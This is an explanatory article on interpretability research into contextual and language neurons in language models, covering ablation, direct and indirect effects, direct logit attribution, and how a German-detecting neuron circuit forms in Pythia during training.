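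GELU produces no strongly negative activations, so the equivalent for contextual neurons in GPT-2 is to study what raises and what lowers the pre-activation. The top and bottom token contributions already show this, which is another reason to keep the bottom lists that DeepSeek R1 left out. Separating the two directions could reveal a difference such as war minus modernity, but it would not separate war from cooking if both raised the pre-activation.

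The verb agreement test tells us little about contextual neurons, because the correct verb form depends on a noun a few words earlier, not on the passage's topic or style. It also used Llama and Gemma, so it couldn't include neuron 1621. A comparable test for context would measure how many neurons a model needs to continue a British article in British spelling, and whether fewer sparse autoencoder features could do the same.

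## What does a model use contextual neurons for?

A contextual neuron can directly raise the model's scores for words that are common in its context, and it can switch on later neurons that complete typical phrases. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) found both effects in a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. The paper also found many neurons that distinguished German from English well but made almost no difference to the model's predictions. Researchers therefore have to change a neuron's activation and measure the effect on predictions to find out whether the model uses it.

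### Ablation

The simplest experiment of this kind is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value:

1. Run the model on text from the neuron's context and record the average loss. The loss at each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token.
2. Run the model on the same text with the neuron's activation fixed at every position, and record the loss again.
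3. Repeat both runs on text from other contexts.

If the loss rises mainly in the neuron's own context, the model probably uses the neuron there.

The fixed value affects the result. Suppose a German neuron's activation is about 4 on German text and 0.2 on English text. Fixing it at 0 removes the signal for German, but also a constant 0.2 that later layers may depend on. Fixing it at its average over equal amounts of both languages, 2.1, would leave the neuron half on everywhere. Quirke and colleagues instead used the average on English text, so that later layers would receive a typical English value even when the text was German.

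Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons by fixing their activations at zero. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and barely affected other contexts. Because the loss is logarithmic, if the original loss were 3, an 8% rise would typically lower the probability the model gives each correct token by about 21%.

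In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether this neuron detected French or another context. The context neurons they show from this model detect sources of text, such as patents, so part of the difference from the French neuron could come from comparing two kinds of context.

If the drop does come from size, the larger model may spread the same work over more neurons. It has about 44 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and the effect was 40 times smaller, so each neuron's effect was roughly proportional to its share of the network. But with only one neuron from each model, this match could be a coincidence. A larger model might also have separate neurons for French legal prose and French conversation, so removing one would barely affect the other. Or later layers might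 recover the missing information from other neurons or from attention to earlier French words.

Ablating groups of neurons would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose ablating any one of 40 French neurons raises the loss by 0.2%. If ablating all 40 together raises it by about 8%, their contributions add up. If it raises the loss by 30%, the neurons were compensating for each other, and the single ablations understated their importance.

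*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar drop with model size. It examined neurons that respond differently to different senses of a word such as "match" or "light", which a model can tell apart only from context. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating about 50 of these neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as ablating a matched control group. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The control groups were the same size, so the drop isn't explained just by 50 neurons being a smaller share of a large model. The changes in predictions were tiny in absolute terms at every model size.

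### Direct and indirect effects

Ablation shows how much a neuron matters but not how it affects the output. A neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. This vector affects the output directly, by reaching the end of the model unchanged, and indirectly, by changing the outputs of later attention heads and MLPs.

To measure the direct effect, researchers:

1. Run the model normally and save the outputs of every later component.
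2. Ablate the neuron and run the model again, replacing the later components' outputs with the saved ones.
3. Calculate the increase in loss.

Only the neuron's own vector has changed, so the later components can't be responsible for the increase. To measure the indirect effect, researchers do the reverse:

1. Run the model with the neuron ablated and save the outputs of every later component.
2. Restore the neuron and run the model again, replacing the later components' outputs with the saved ones.
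3. Calculate the increase in loss.

The two effects on the loss need not add up to the total. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1 to the score of the correct next token, and causes later neurons to add another 3. Without either contribution, the token would have a probability of 0.5:

| Contribution removed | Probability of correct token | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.018 | – |
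| Direct | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Indirect | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.295 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.675 |

Removing both contributions does about twice as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. While one contribution remains, the model still favours the correct token, so removing the other does less damage.

Direct logit attribution shows which tokens a neuron's direct effect favours. It needs only the weights:

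1. Take the vector d that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation.
2. For each token t in the vocabulary, take its vector u_t from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token.
3. Calculate d · u_t. A positive result means that the neuron raises the token's score, and a negative one means that it lowers it.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this to neurons that are active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones. But the lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress". A full stop often comes before a name in a web address, so this suggests that the neurons also help to write web addresses, a use that the label "end of sentence" doesn't cover.

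### A German neuron

Quirke and colleagues studied the neuron L3N669 most closely. It is number 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which is the fourth of six layers because numbering starts at 0. They found it by sparse probing on proceedings of the European Parliament, and its activation distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.97. The probe's data contained only these two languages, so the score doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to Dutch or Swedish.

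In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 raised the loss on German text by over 10%. Both the direct and indirect effects were large.

To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in German and in English, then removed those without letters and those frequent in both, which left 188 per language. Using direct logit attribution, they found that L3N669 strongly raises the scores of the German tokens and has almost no effect on the English ones. This alone would improve predictions, because a model that has detected German text should assign higher probability to common German words even when it has little other information about the next token.

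The indirect effect involves later neurons that respond to common German word sequences and raise the score of the token that completes them. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams because the later neurons complete them only when L3N669 is active. They focused on trigrams, where the model predicts the third token from the first two.

They selected 189 trigrams by searching German text for tokens that the intact model predicted well and whose loss rose a great deal when they ablated L3N669, more through the indirect effect than the direct one. To check that the prediction didn't depend on the rest of the sentence, they placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German ones. These 20 tokens make the text recognizable as German but don't form a meaningful sentence.

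Ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, mostly through the indirect effect. But Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they chose trigrams for which the neuron matters. The result shows that the model has contextual n-grams, but not what share of German sequences work this way, or whether L3N669 has other uses. The contextual n-grams also don't correspond one-to-one with later neurons.

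### How the German circuit forms during training

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models, called checkpoints, throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could repeat these measurements at different stages. The ability to detect German and the ability to complete the trigrams both appeared abruptly around checkpoint 10. At first the two abilities were independent. L3N669 reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but at checkpoint 20, ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. Its effect on the trigrams was negligible until about checkpoint 30, when its F1 reached 0.97. The model's dependence on the neuron then grew gradually, and by checkpoint 100, ablating it raised the loss on German text by over 10%.

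Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one built from parts that already exist. The circuit formed slowly, which complicates the hypothesis that a model's abilities consist of small pieces, each learned in a sudden step. The researchers don't claim to have refuted that hypothesis, partly because the early jump may not have been a natural step. Most of the model's abilities in English and German improved at the same time as this jump, while the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was still rising to its planned maximum.

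L3N669 was also unusual. The researchers found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that had an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most stopped distinguishing the languages between checkpoints 10 and 15. Ablating most of the 229 individually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Similarly, in image classifiers, neurons that respond to a single class of image appear early in training and later disappear.

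A high F1 therefore shows only that a neuron's activation carries information about the context. For example, a neuron might help with spelling by responding to letter combinations that are common in German. Its activation would separate the languages even if no later component used it for that purpose. The model may also use a neuron even if removing it has no effect. While dozens of German neurons existed at once, the others could have made up for the loss of any one. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model learns so many of these neurons so early.

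### Why link the trigrams to the detector?

It is also unclear why the model makes the trigrams depend on L3N669. Its predictions of the trigrams improved only marginally after the early jump, so the dependence seems to help little on them. Quirke and colleagues conjecture that it reduces interference. The later neurons probably detect word sequences in superposition, so unrelated text may partly activate them. Requiring a German context would prevent many of these false activations.

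We can see how this might work with an invented neuron. Let m measure how well the recent tokens match a German sequence, with a value of 2 for a full match and 1.5 for an accidental partial match in English. Early in training, the neuron's pre-activation is m − 1. Later it is m + g − 3, where g is 2 if L3N669 is active and 0 if it isn't:

| Text | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
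| Full match in German | 1 | 1 |
| Partial match in English | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Full match in German, L3N669 ablated | 1 | −1 |

The neuron's response to the German sequence is the same in both versions, so predictions of the trigram don't improve. But the later version no longer responds to the English text, and ablating L3N669 now prevents it from completing the German sequence. This explanation fits what Quirke and colleagues observed, but they offer it only as speculation. To test it, researchers could compare how strongly unrelated English text activates the later neurons at checkpoints 20 and 100.

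### Language neurons in larger models

Studies of larger models usually ablate many neurons at once. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron and domain, they calculated

share = average size of activation in the domain / sum of these averages over all four domains

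A neuron equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. For each domain, they ranked the neurons by share, set the top 2% to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

Averaged over the four domains, ablating the contextual neurons raised the loss in the matching domain by 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, beyond the effect of random ablation. The average effect on the other domains was close to zero. The largest increase was 8.58, for Chinese in Mistral 7B, while the loss on English rose by only 0.013. An increase of 8.58 means the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of more than 5,000.

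So single neurons may matter less in large models, but groups can still be essential. Armstrong and colleagues also say that larger models depend more on these groups. The evidence for this is weak, because their three models come from different developers and differ in more than size. Their preprint is also inconsistent about how concentrated the damage is. In one place they attribute about 94% of the maximum damage to the top 2% of neurons, and in another an average of 72%.

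Many of the ablated neurons may not be contextual, either. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, where they could help produce words instead of detecting the language. Removing neurons that help produce words would be just as damaging as removing ones that detect the language. A fixed-token test could distinguish the two kinds.

A neuron's domain also doesn't always indicate what the model uses it for. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random ablation did. Zeroing the English neurons had little effect in two of the three models. The test used only 150 problems, but the drop for code is too large and consistent to be noise. Neurons that appear to detect code therefore seem to contribute to step-by-step calculation in ordinary prose.

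Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, report much weaker results for neurons chosen by activation. They worked with Llama 2 7B and used LAPE, which selects neurons according to how often they are active in each language. Their own method, CRANE, instead traces the model's output backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. They then set the selected neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. These are the scores for the Vietnamese neurons:

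| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Selected by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Without the neurons that LAPE selected, the model did slightly better in Vietnamese. Removing CRANE's neurons made it much worse in Vietnamese, but also lowered its English score by almost 11 points. Le and Li describe such neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. However, removing the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score less than removing random ones did, which doesn't fit the claim that the method consistently finds neurons the target language needs.

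The tests also leave little room for scores to fall. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the Chinese score started less than 10 points above that. Choosing an answer is also different from predicting text. A model might still understand a question well enough to pick an option even if it could no longer write fluently in the language. This may help explain why Armstrong and colleagues, who measured loss on running text, found such large effects with a method also based on activations.

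Earlier methods for finding language neurons count a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, so they miss the strongly negative activations of gated neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full range of activations across languages. In two models, ablating the neurons it selects did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as ablating those selected by earlier methods, and did little damage to other languages.

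Choosing neurons by their estimated effect can also produce small groups that selectively affect certain tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The language tasks test general linguistic ability, so the result doesn't show that the neurons respond to any particular context.

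### Have topical neurons had the same tests?

The evidence for topics is much weaker. Armstrong and colleagues repeated their experiment with four groups of school and university subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any group, whereas about 1% did for a language or code. A probe could still identify the subject with over 85% accuracy. Ablating a subject's neurons reduced accuracy on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models develop separate sets of neurons only where the training text uses different tokens, as Chinese and English do.

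But this test could easily miss a neuron for a narrower topic. Suppose a war neuron has an average activation of 2 on questions about military history, which make up 5% of the humanities questions, and 0.1 on everything else. Its average over the humanities is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195, so its share is

0.195 / (0.195 + 3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.39

The neuron would not meet the 0.60 threshold even though it is 20 times as active on war as on any other subject. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that narrower categories might reveal structure that isn't visible with their four groups.

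Culture falls somewhere between language and topic. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting culture-specific neurons to zero made predictions worse mainly on text about the matching culture, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Neurons specific to a culture but not to its language accounted for about 76% of the damage, so language alone doesn't explain the result.

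Nordfors tested topics more directly, by asking a model to name both the topic of a text and the abstract pattern it described, such as a tipping point. When Nordfors silenced the topic's neurons, the model could still name the pattern but not the topic. Silencing the pattern's neurons had the opposite effect. However, each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model. This is evidence that a model needs certain large groups of neurons to identify a topic, but it shows little about any single neuron.

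No published study appears to have ablated a single neuron for religion or war and separated its direct and indirect effects, as Quirke and colleagues did for German. The closest test of a single neuron is probably the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on their neuron for US patent documents, though patents differ from other text in style and format as well as subject. Gibson compared the predicted and true inputs of GPT-2 Small's neurons for religion and astronomy, but didn't test how the model's predictions change without them.

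Researchers could easily run such a test on neuron 508 by fixing its activation at its average on ordinary prose and measuring the loss on articles about astronomy, physics and cooking. If the loss rose only on astronomy, that would show that the model uses the neuron there, and patching the later layers would show how. The neuron is in the first layer, so it probably acts mostly through the eleven layers that follow, and direct logit attribution might reveal little of its role.

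Researchers could run an even more precise test with dialect. After a long British passage, they could compare the model's scores for "colour" and "color" with neuron 704 intact and with its activation fixed at its average on American text. If the preference for "colour" hardly changed, they should ablate neuron 300 as well before concluding that the model uses neither neuron, because each might compensate for the loss of the other.
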